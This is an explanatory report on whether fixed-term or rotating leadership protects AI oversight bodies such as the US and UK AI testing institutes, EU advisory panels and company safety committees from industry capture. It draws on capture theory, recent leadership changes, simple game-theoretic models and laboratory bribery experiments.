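# Does rotating leadership protect AI oversight bodies from capture or weaken them?

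## What are capture and entrenchment, and what does rotation mean?

An AI oversight body is an organisation that tests, reviews or can restrain the companies that develop artificial intelligence. Some are government bodies, some are part of the companies, and some are private firms that work for a fee. Each has a head, usually a chair or director, who decides much of what the body examines and how closely. Over the years, that person may come to see things as the companies do, or may become so established that nobody can challenge them. One proposed remedy is rotating leadership, which requires the head to step down on a date set in advance, however good or bad their work has been. People in auditing, bank supervision and government have long disagreed about whether such a rule protects a body or weakens it, and most of the experience with rotation comes from those fields.

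### What the bodies do and what a chair controls

A government AI institute employs technical staff who test models, look for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Its head typically decides which models and dangers get the staff's time, hires the testers, signs the findings and negotiates with companies for access. An expert panel mostly advises. For example, the 60 experts on the EU's scientific panel alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, according to the European Commission. The panel's chair has less power than an institute's head. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission consults the chair before it assigns members to a task, and the chair can ask for a hearing with outside parties once three members want one.

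A company safety committee, usually a group of directors or senior staff, reviews risks before a launch. Its chair decides what reaches the meeting and which questions management has to answer, while working inside a company that wants to ship the product. An outside auditor checks a developer's practices against a standard. The person who leads that work resembles the lead partner in a financial audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in 2003 that the lead partner has ultimate responsibility for the audit and a close relationship with the client's senior management.

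Control of the agenda is the hardest of these powers to see from outside, because keeping a danger off the agenda doesn't produce a document that critics can attack, as signing a lenient report does.

### Capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry can use the state's power to coerce to win subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, it gives political parties votes and resources. Each voter loses too little from any single favour to study it, while the industry stands to gain a great deal. Stigler gave the example of truck limits in the early 1930s, when Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and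 so competed with the railways.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein had already described agencies dominated by industry in the 1950s, and Stigler added an economic explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese also think that he overstated the power of business and assumed, without showing it, that private and public interests conflict. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, which was hard to reconcile with a theory that regulation protects an industry from new competitors.

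In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reprint the letter and caution that it is only a prediction by an interested observer, with no evidence that it came true. The prediction also concerns the commission's age, which does not change when a new chair takes over.

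An AI oversight body is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees and away from the public interest it was set up to serve. Carpenter and Moss also require the shift to be consistent or repeated, and to result from the industry's intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could prove wrong, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. The public interest is hard to define, but Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from the statutes a legislature has passed. For a company committee, which has no statute, the founding charter could serve instead. Intent matters less for choosing a tenure rule than for assigning blame, because a chair who has come to favour the companies does the same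 harm whether or not anyone planned it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would do better to scrap or wholly replace the arrangement. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule that drives out much of a weakly captured body's competence could leave the public worse off than the capture did.

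Regulators can have contact with industry without being captured. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), argue that some industry participation is desirable because regulators need the technical knowledge. They also observe that most commentators on AI use "capture" only in Stigler's sense, in which established firms welcome strict licensing because it keeps out newcomers. Capture can also produce weak rules, or none.

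It works in at least three ways, and a new chair does not disturb them equally.

The first is capture by reward. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) summarises the older theory, in which officials favour an industry because they gain by it. Bribery is the crude form, but more often an agency depends on the firms for its funds, firms support legislators who then pressure the agency, or an official hopes for a better-paid job in the industry. The movement of people between an oversight body and the companies it oversees is called the revolving door. It can affect a chair's decisions without any bargain, because the chair knows who hires former chairs.

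Capture by information doesn't require a bad motive. A body can act in good faith and still depend on what the companies tell it and, in words that Kwak quotes from the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". *Information capture* originally meant flooding an agency with more material than it can digest, as in Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An AI oversight body could suffer from either, but dependence looks like the bigger danger where the developer holds the model and the training records and employs most of the people who understand them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this gap in knowledge, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the features that make AI especially prone to capture.

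Another form is capture by shared outlook, in which regulators come to think like the industry. Engstrom (2013) describes this as a "creeping colonization of ideas." Kwak traces it to people's habits of trusting those they count as their own group, deferring to those of higher status, and listening to those they meet socially. He tells of a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff who were setting up a new US consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that such influence is nearly impossible to prove, because a person who has absorbed an industry's view can always give respectable reasons for it. The influence also isn't limited to an agency's leader. Bagley notes in *Agency Hygiene* that capture is hard to uproot once it has become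 part of an agency's culture.

A departing chair takes friendships and career hopes along. The body's dependence on company data stays behind.

### Entrenchment and political control

Entrenchment is a separate problem in which a leader becomes hard to remove or challenge, whether or not any company benefits. A chair in their twelfth year who hired every senior tester, writes the agenda alone, and knows more about the job than anyone in the appointing authority (the person or body that chooses, renews or dismisses the chair) is entrenched, but may still be very strict with developers. Someone who comes from a developer and expects to return to it may be captured on the first day, before they could become entrenched. A fixed end date deals with entrenchment directly by removing the leader. It helps against capture only to the extent that the capture built up during the chair's time in office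 and lies in the chair more than in the institution.

Governments can also control an oversight body for their own ends, and some writers count this as capture. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) lists government and politicians alongside industry among those with powerful incentives to influence or capture regulators. Political control should have its own name, though, because the usual defence against it can make entrenchment worse. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) said in 2021 that many governments give economic regulators some independence to limit political influence. In most of the countries the OECD examined, the law also restricts the grounds for dismissing a regulator's leaders. A chair whom no minister can dismiss is protected from political pressure but can more easily become entrenched. A fixed term keeps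 that protection while limiting the chair's time in office. But if the same minister appoints every successor, frequent rotation gives that minister more chances to appoint an ally.

### Rotation and the rules that resemble it

Strictly speaking, rotation means replacing an office-holder on a schedule that a rule sets in advance. Turnover is any change of office-holder, including resignations and dismissals that no rule required. In ordinary speech, people use "rotation" for several arrangements that have quite different effects.

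Suppose the board has five members, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, and Ana starts as chair. She wants to stay, the appointing authority renews her whenever the rules allow, and the others are next in line in alphabetical order. These assumptions hold in every row of the table except the last, where Ana leaves after a year to work for an AI developer, a new government dismisses Ben, and Chloe fills in until the authority chooses Dev.

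| Rule | Who chairs in years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| No rule | Ana throughout |
| Rotation among sitting members every two years | Ana 1–2, Ben 3–4, Chloe 5–6, Dev 7–8, Eva 9–10 |
| Term limit: at most two four-year terms | Ana 1–8, Ben 9–10 |
| Single non-renewable term of five years | Ana 1–5, Ben 6–10 |
| Staggered terms: five-year renewable seats, one ending each year | Ana throughout |
| Four-year term, then a four-year cooling-off period before returning to the chair | Ana 1–4, Ben 5–8, Ana 9–10 |
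| Two-year cooling-off period before working for an overseen company | Ana throughout |
| Unplanned turnover | Ana 1, Ben 2–4, Chloe 5, Dev 6–10 |

Rotating the chair among sitting members produces the most chairs but the least turnover in membership. Ana is still a member in year 10, so the board keeps her knowledge, but a company that had won over the whole board would also keep its influence. Each new chair already knows the files, which makes the handover easy but means the chair brings a less fresh perspective.

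Under a two-term limit, Ana has a reason in year 4 to please whoever decides on her second term. A single term removes that reason from the start, but it also removes the hope of reappointment, which can keep a chair diligent as well as compliant. The change in behaviour once reappointment is impossible is called the last-term effect, and a chair with a single term is in that position throughout. Even a simple term limit needs a rule for a chair who takes over midway through a term. On the EU's scientific panel, for instance, a replacement serves only the remainder of the term.

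Staggered terms preserve the board's institutional memory, since four members stay whenever a seat changes hands, and they keep any one government from replacing everybody at once. They do not by themselves limit how long a chair serves. There are two kinds of cooling-off period. One bars a former chair from returning to the post for a time. The SEC applies a similar rule to lead audit partners, who serve five years and then must stay away for five. The other bars former officials from working for the companies they oversaw, and according to the OECD such restrictions are common for the heads of regulators. This second kind does not limit how long Ana can stay as chair, only the reward she might receive from those companies afterwards.

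Unplanned turnover gave the board four chairs in ten years, more than the term limit or the single term did. But nobody knew the dates beforehand, so no successor could shadow the incumbent for a few months before taking over. A developer's offer determined the date of the first change and a change of government determined the second, so neither came at a neutral moment. A count of past chairs is therefore weak evidence of whether a body has the protection that rotation is supposed to give.

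### What the two sides expect

Supporters of rotation worry that familiarity can weaken oversight. A chair who has dealt with the same company for years may accept an explanation once and never ask about it again. A successor has no stake in that judgement and can reopen it, which is what auditors mean by a fresh look. Knowing that a successor will go through the files may also make the incumbent more careful.

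Opponents of rotation argue that it deprives a body of the experience its chair has gained. Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument in 1788 against barring American presidents from re-election, in an essay reprinted in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 2, Section 1, Clause 1*. He also worried about former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts". Critics add that rotation weakens leadership. A company can stall a chair who leaves in six months, and permanent staff may quietly run a body whose chairs change often.

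The SEC weighed the value of a fresh look against the value of continuity by considering how much responsibility an audit partner had for final decisions and how close that partner was to the client's senior management. Lead partners ranked high on both counts and came under the strictest rule, while specialists whom the team only consulted did not have to rotate. By these criteria, the head of an institute who signs findings and negotiates with developers for access is a strong candidate for rotation, and the chair of a purely advisory panel is a weaker one. The SEC's critics objected that some countries and specialities had few qualified people to rotate in, an objection that applies to both roles.

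Stigler thought that preaching to commissioners was useless, and that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. If he was right, a new chair who faces the old rewards will behave much as the last one did. With rotation, the body will then lose experience and gain very little protection from capture, unless the rule also changes what a chair can hope to gain from the companies.

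## Who leads AI oversight bodies now, and for how long?

As of December 2026, no published rule limits how long one person may lead the American or the British government institute that tests AI models. Most written limits apply to advisory bodies, such as those the European Union has set up. The table below first lists bodies that cap total service, then those with a fixed term but no stated cap, and finally those with neither. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, so it isn't an AI oversight body, but it shows what a tenure rule at a technology company can look like.

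| Body | Who chooses its head | Term and renewal limit | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Board | Member states' representatives, from among themselves | Representatives: three years, renewable once. Chair: set by the Board's own rules | No full term has ended |
| EU advisory forum | Members elect two co-chairs | Co-chairs: two years, renewable once | No full term has ended |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs | Members: three years, at most three terms | First members reach the cap in 2029 |
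| EU scientific panel | Members, from among themselves | Members: 24 months, renewable | No full term has ended |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Members elect two co-chairs | Members: three years | First terms run to 2029 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, who also elect new trustees | Trustees: one year, no stated cap | Two of five founding trustees had resigned by April 2024 |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Chair: dated appointments, no stated cap. Director: no stated term | Same chair from 2023 to at least June 2026; three directors |
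| US centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department, with the White House intervening | None | First director left in 2025, two more in 2026; acting director since July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board it belongs to | None announced | One change of chair, in September 2024 |

Only the first three bodies in the table rotate their leaders in anything close to the strict sense, and they have little or no power over the release of AI models. The EU's Board and forum advise and coordinate. The two government institutes test models before release and OpenAI's committee can delay a launch, but none of these three limits how long its leaders serve. The table omits outside auditors because their terms depend on contracts with developers rather than appointments.

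### The US centre

Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to run it in February 2024. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked there from April 2024 until January 2025; Stanford lent him to the government for free. Reich (2025) recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Congress neither authorised nor funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of "couch change". Because no statute established the institute, its director had no statutory term or protection from dismissal.

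Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump took office. A month later, as far as Reich knew, everyone who had left had chosen to, most of the staff hired under Joe Biden remained, and no company had withdrawn from the voluntary testing arrangement. The work apparently survived the loss of the first director. Kelly's other post, chair of an international network of AI institutes, stayed empty until members elected the UK institute's director in July 2025, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*.

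The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In April 2026 it picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, and dropped him within days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the commerce secretary that the administration had ousted Burns four days into the job, but The Daily Signal reported in *SCOOP* that he was still going through onboarding when the department chose someone else.

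The reason for Burns's removal is also uncertain. The department thanked Burns and said it had decided to go in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. If so, this was a case of political control. Critics of the revolving door might still have objected that Burns came from a company whose models the centre tests, but the department did not give that as its reason.

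His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Immediately before taking over, Fall was an adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official then said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But in April, the department had introduced Fall to The Daily Signal simply as "the next Director".

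Arvind Raman became acting director. He also heads the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre. NIST (2026) had announced his arrival from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, just two weeks before Fall resigned. The department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by November. Burns and Fall together led the centre for about three of the 22 months between Kelly's departure and December 2026.

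Several of the centre's other troubles began while Fall was in office, before the post became vacant. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a section of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while officials put a new executive order on AI into effect. Fall's staff had apparently tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, days before the government imposed export controls on both. According to Transformer, the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and cabinet members fought out among themselves.

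Despite the halt in publication, the centre and its British counterpart released a joint assessment in July of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Khanna quoted from it in August. He complained that the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to study them and publish as appropriate.

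By November the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and still lacked a permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House had also grown closer, because centre officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being nearer the president could bring it more prominence and money.

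The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The American case is evidence about dismissals and vacancies but provides little evidence about rotation, because no rule set the date of any departure. A fixed term alone would not have saved Burns, since an administration that can dismiss a director at will can do so on the fourth day of a five-year term. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's role into law, which Transformer argues would help to insulate it from politics. That would make the centre harder to abolish or neglect, but it would not protect the director unless the law also limited the grounds for dismissal.

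Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to another department, because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. They are concerned about who appoints the director, and replacing directors on a fixed schedule would not change that.

### The UK institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has kept the same chair while its directors have changed. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June 2023, when the body was called the Foundation Model Taskforce. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists a first appointment of 18 months, to December 2024, and a further year to 9 December 2025. The institute's website still listed him as chair in June 2026, so the government had evidently kept him on at least twice.

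Short appointments with no stated cap give ministers frequent opportunities to replace a chair who annoys them, and let a chair who pleases them stay indefinitely. This gives some protection against entrenchment, but only if ministers want to use it, and it offers the chair less security than a single long term would.

The department dealt with Hogarth's ties to industry by restricting his investments and his role at the investment firm Plural. He agreed to sell his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 value, so that he would not profit from events after he became chair, and gave up any personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He remained a partner at Plural, but agreed to stay out of its decisions on companies within the institute's scope and not to share what he learned as chair. These measures applied from his appointment, whereas a term limit would not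 have addressed his investments while he was chair.

The UK AI Security Institute has had three directors. The first, Oliver Ilott, was promoted to a more senior AI post in the parent department in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, had become interim director. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, interpreted the appointment as a shift from safety towards security and defence. On that reading, a new head can change a body's priorities without any pressure from a company.

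Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology founder, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Nate Burnikell joined as chief strategy officer. By the end of November, when de Zoete and Burnikell wrote their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute was describing both as its directors.

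None of these changes followed a published timetable, but the institute could still draw on much of its experience. De Zoete had helped to set the institute up. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott went on to lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute's technical research, gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer in September for personal reasons and became vice-chair. Leung would also advise Ilott's taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

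This continuity may mean less scrutiny of the choices made when the institute was founded, since de Zoete has less reason than an outsider to question them.

The British institute also shows that a testing body can keep working under a temporary director. Beaumont was interim director for most of a year, and the institute went on finding flaws in new models during that time. Transformer noted in July 2026 that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But the two bodies differ too much in money, size and political backing for anyone to isolate the effect of stable leadership. The British institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer estimated that it had almost six times the centre's funding and over three times its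 staff.

### Expert and intergovernmental bodies

The EU AI Act of 2024 created three bodies with different tenure rules. One is the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. Under Article 65, each member state sends a representative to the Board for a three-year term, renewable once. One of the representatives chairs the Board, and together they set the length of the chair's term in rules of procedure, which they adopt by a two-thirds majority. Nobody can therefore chair the Board for more than six years, but the Act leaves it to the representatives to decide whether to set a shorter limit on themselves.

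The advisory forum under Article 67 is more open to industry by design. The Commission picks its members from large and small companies, civil society and universities. They serve for two years, which the Commission can extend by up to four more. The members elect two co-chairs, who serve two years and can be re-elected once. Two EU agencies and three European standards organisations also hold permanent seats. The limit on co-chairs' terms is useful, but with companies in the forum, the balance of members probably matters more than how long any of them has served.

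Article 68 set up the scientific panel, whose experts must be independent of AI providers. Members serve renewable 24-month terms and elect one of their own as chair. The panel can alert the AI Office, which gives it more influence over developers than the forum has. But its terms have no stated limit on renewals, making this the weakest of the three EU rules against entrenchment. The Commission also chooses the members, so those who hope to stay have some reason to keep on good terms with it.

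The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and has no power over AI developers. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Both groups of countries therefore hold the post at once, which removes one common reason for rotating it.

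All 40 members of the UN panel started in February 2026, so their terms all end in 2029. Unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them, the panel will lose its entire membership at once, which staggered terms are meant to prevent. The UN and EU rules show only what their drafters thought sensible. No first term has ended, so there is no record yet of whether turnover makes the members more independent or only less experienced.

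### Company bodies

Under the charter of Meta's Oversight Board, members serve three-year terms, up to a maximum of three. Trustees, who manage the Board's money separately from the company, decide on renewals. They can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case. The US centre's director has neither a term limit nor such protection from dismissal. However, nine years is a long time to serve, and Meta wrote the charter, chose the first co-chairs and supplied the money. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but they don't cover whether the company may release a new AI model.

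Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company's products indirectly, through the board. Its trustees, who hold no financial stake in Anthropic, can choose and remove a share of the directors that was designed to grow into a majority. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only the trustees have to approve another term, which keeps management out of the decision but could also allow a group of like-minded trustees to re-elect one another for as long as they wished.

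The Trust's early departures were due to trustees' other jobs, not expiring terms. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend), left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee changed its chair once and then kept the new one. The company's board formed the committee in May 2024, with board chair Bret Taylor as its chair and chief executive Sam Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to review projects that he ran. In September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Time reported that Kolter had joined the board the month before and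 that Altman left the committee.

No rule required this fresh start. OpenAI chose to make it, and changed much more than the chair. If the committee has been tougher since then, Altman's departure from it may explain more of the change than Kolter's arrival. Kolter was still chair two years later, in September 2026, and OpenAI has not announced when the next chair will take over.

That month the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join the boards of both the non-profit and the company, but the Foundation's announcement describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement gives no term length for either appointment.

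Within about three years, Christiano had held posts at a trust overseeing Anthropic, at the government body that tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and on OpenAI's safety committee. The Foundation presents him as an independent voice who will challenge the industry's assumptions, and such a committee needs his technical knowledge. But his career is also an example of the revolving door, and a cap on tenure would not have affected it because he did not stay long in any post.

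Christiano was still in government when he took the new post. The OpenAI Foundation described him as a current senior technical adviser at the US centre, and added in a footnote that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal deals with the obvious conflict, but it also keeps one of the centre's most experienced evaluators out of its main work, which is evaluating models.

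## How could changing the chair prevent capture, and what could it cost?

Changing the chair can prevent capture when the capture depends on a relationship between one chair and one company, because such a relationship takes time to become useful to them. But the body also loses much of what the chair has learned. Nobody has measured either effect in an AI oversight body. Two simple models with invented numbers can illustrate what has to be true for rotation to work and how its benefits might compare with its drawbacks.

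### Favours that depend on a future

Suppose a company and a chair exchange favours once a year. The chair goes easy on one of the company's AI models in return for generous access, public praise and invitations. Either side could gain by breaking the bargain, since the chair could enjoy the favours and then win credit by publishing a harsh report, and the company could get its lenient report and then withhold what it promised. No court would enforce the bargain, so each side keeps to it only because breaking it would end the exchange.

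Let g be the one-time gain from breaking the deal and v the value of each future round in which the deal continues. The next round counts for only a fraction δ of the present one, because people give less weight to later rewards. There is also a chance q that a new chair takes over before the next round, and the model assumes that the deal then ends. Seen from today, the next round is worth x times v, where x = δ(1−q), the round after that is worth x² times v, and so on. The whole series adds up to v·x/(1−x), so the deal lasts only if

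g ≤ v·x/(1−x)

The table uses v = 1, g = 3 and δ = 0.9, so breaking the deal yields the same as keeping it for three undiscounted rounds.

| Chance of a new chair each year (q) | Average time in post | Value of the future deal | Does the deal last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 9.00 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 4.26 | Yes |
| 1/6 | 6 years | 3.00 | Only just |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 2.08 | No |

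In this model, rotation ends the deal only if the average time in post falls below a threshold. Cutting the average from 20 years to 10 leaves the deal in place, but cutting it from 10 years to 4 ends it.

The threshold depends heavily on how often the two sides meet. If they trade favours every quarter, with the same g and v in each round and the same discount over a full year, the deal holds as long as the chance of a new chair is below 23% a quarter, which is equivalent to chairs staying in post for more than about 13 months on average. An institute that tests several of a developer's models each year is closer to the quarterly case than the annual one.

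A successor may also inherit the deal. *Can staff-rotation of verifiers and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014) cites theoretical work from the 1990s in which corrupt cooperation survives among constantly changing partners, because each betrayal sets off a spreading refusal to cooperate. The pool of people who could lead an AI institute may be small enough for reputations to spread in this way.

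And the model covers only exchanges. A chair who sincerely shares the industry's outlook, or who goes easy on companies to avoid public criticism, has no deal to lose.

### When both sides know the end date

In the model above, the chair can change in any year. Rotation by rule fixes the date, which in theory makes a deal much harder to sustain, through what game theorists call unravelling. In the last year, the chair has no future benefits from the deal to lose, and so gains by breaking it. The company can foresee this and offers nothing that year. The chair then has no reason to keep the deal in the second-last year either, so it fails there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

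Taken literally, this reasoning would mean that a fixed 30-year term prevents such deals as surely as a three-year term. That is hard to believe, and the reasoning requires each side to be certain that the other reasons the same way. People may simply count the years left. If they do, and neither expects the other to break the deal first, the numbers in the table give a less extreme result. Keeping the deal is worth more than breaking it as long as at least four years remain after the current one. In a ten-year term, the deal would last through year 6 and collapse in year 7. In a five-year term it would collapse in year 2, and in a four-year term it would never start.

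The same logic explains the last-term effect. A chair who hopes for reappointment also has an unwritten bargain with the appointing authority, which ends in the final term. The chair is then free to be strict if the minister wanted leniency towards developers, but has less reason to be thorough if the minister rewarded thorough testing. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger, but there is some evidence from auditors who face a compulsory change. The chair's next employer also matters more as the end of the term approaches.

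Officials may also rush to profit before they rotate out. *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review by the anti-corruption research centre U4, describes customs officers in Benin who paid bribes to get lucrative posts and then became more corrupt themselves, partly to recover the money.

### Bribery in the laboratory

In 1998, the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. The economist Klaus Abbink then tested the idea in a game that participants, most of them students, played for money at the University of Bonn. He published the study as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004), and an earlier working paper, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999), has the full design and results.

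Each session had 18 participants, half playing firms and half playing public officials, and lasted 30 rounds. In each round a firm could offer its official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency, after paying a fee of 2. If the official accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount and there was a 0.3% chance of discovery, in which case both players lost everything they had earned and had to stop playing. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave both players 36 talers, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but cost each of the 16 other participants 3.

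If the firm offers 6 talers, it pays 8 including the fee, and the official receives 18. If the official returns the favour, both finish the round with 48 talers, 12 more than each would get without a bribe, while the other participants together lose 48. An official who keeps the bribe but decides honestly finishes with 54, or 6 more. In the first model's terms, the official's g is 6 and v is 12, so the deal is easy to sustain between partners who expect to meet again.

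In one version of the game, 18 pairs stayed together throughout. In the other, 54 people played with a randomly chosen partner each round and could not tell whether they had played with that person before.

| | Fixed pairs | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds with the corrupt decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average earnings per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

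When partners changed, bribe offers fell by 44% and corrupt decisions by 67%. Officials who received a bribe were also less likely to return the favour. In fixed pairs, a firm offered 3.43 talers more on average after a corrupt decision than after an honest one. With changing partners the difference was only 1.20 talers, since the firm could no longer reward the official who had helped it. This is the mechanism in the first model.

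Two results fit the theory less well. The fixed pairs kept trading bribes even though they knew the game would end after 30 rounds, so their cooperation did not unravel completely. Corruption also persisted when partners changed every round and neither side had future dealings to protect. Some people repay a favour even when they have nothing more to gain.

Later experiments disagree about who changes their behaviour.

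Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied officials who had committed to returning bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. German firms bribed less as a result, but the effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* describes a modified version of Abbink's game in which bribery was lower without rotation, the opposite of the original result. The number of rounds between rotations made no difference.

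An experiment with three players resembles AI oversight more closely, because a developer may face both an outside auditor and a government body. *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) had a firm report its emissions, a verifier check the report and an official decide whether to inspect. Firms and verifiers became more truthful only when both the verifier and the official rotated, and no form of rotation significantly changed how the officials behaved. Early results from the same project had shown that rotating the officials alone also reduced false reporting, but the published article did not confirm this. If the pattern extends to real institutions, changing an institute's chair while the same auditor stays with the same developer may achieve little.

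These experiments are good at isolating a cause. Abbink used the same software and almost the same instructions for both versions, so the change of partner is the most likely reason for the difference, although the results for fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment. His instructions didn't mention bribery, which kept participants from acting out a moral role but also removed much of the shame and professional duty that a real official might feel. *Subject Pool Effects in a Corruption Experiment* (Alatas, Cameron and colleagues) found that Indonesian public servants tolerated corruption significantly less than Indonesian students did. The amount of bribery among students is therefore a poor guide to the amount among officials, even if rotation affects both groups in the same direction.

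Abbink's experiment differs most from a real oversight body in the speed of rotation. Its officials changed partners after every decision, while the German rule moves people every five years. A chair who deals with one developer for five years resembles an official in a fixed pair for most of that time. The game also left out the drawbacks of rotation, as Abbink acknowledged, and it could not reproduce how a body depends on company data or slowly adopts an industry's way of thinking.

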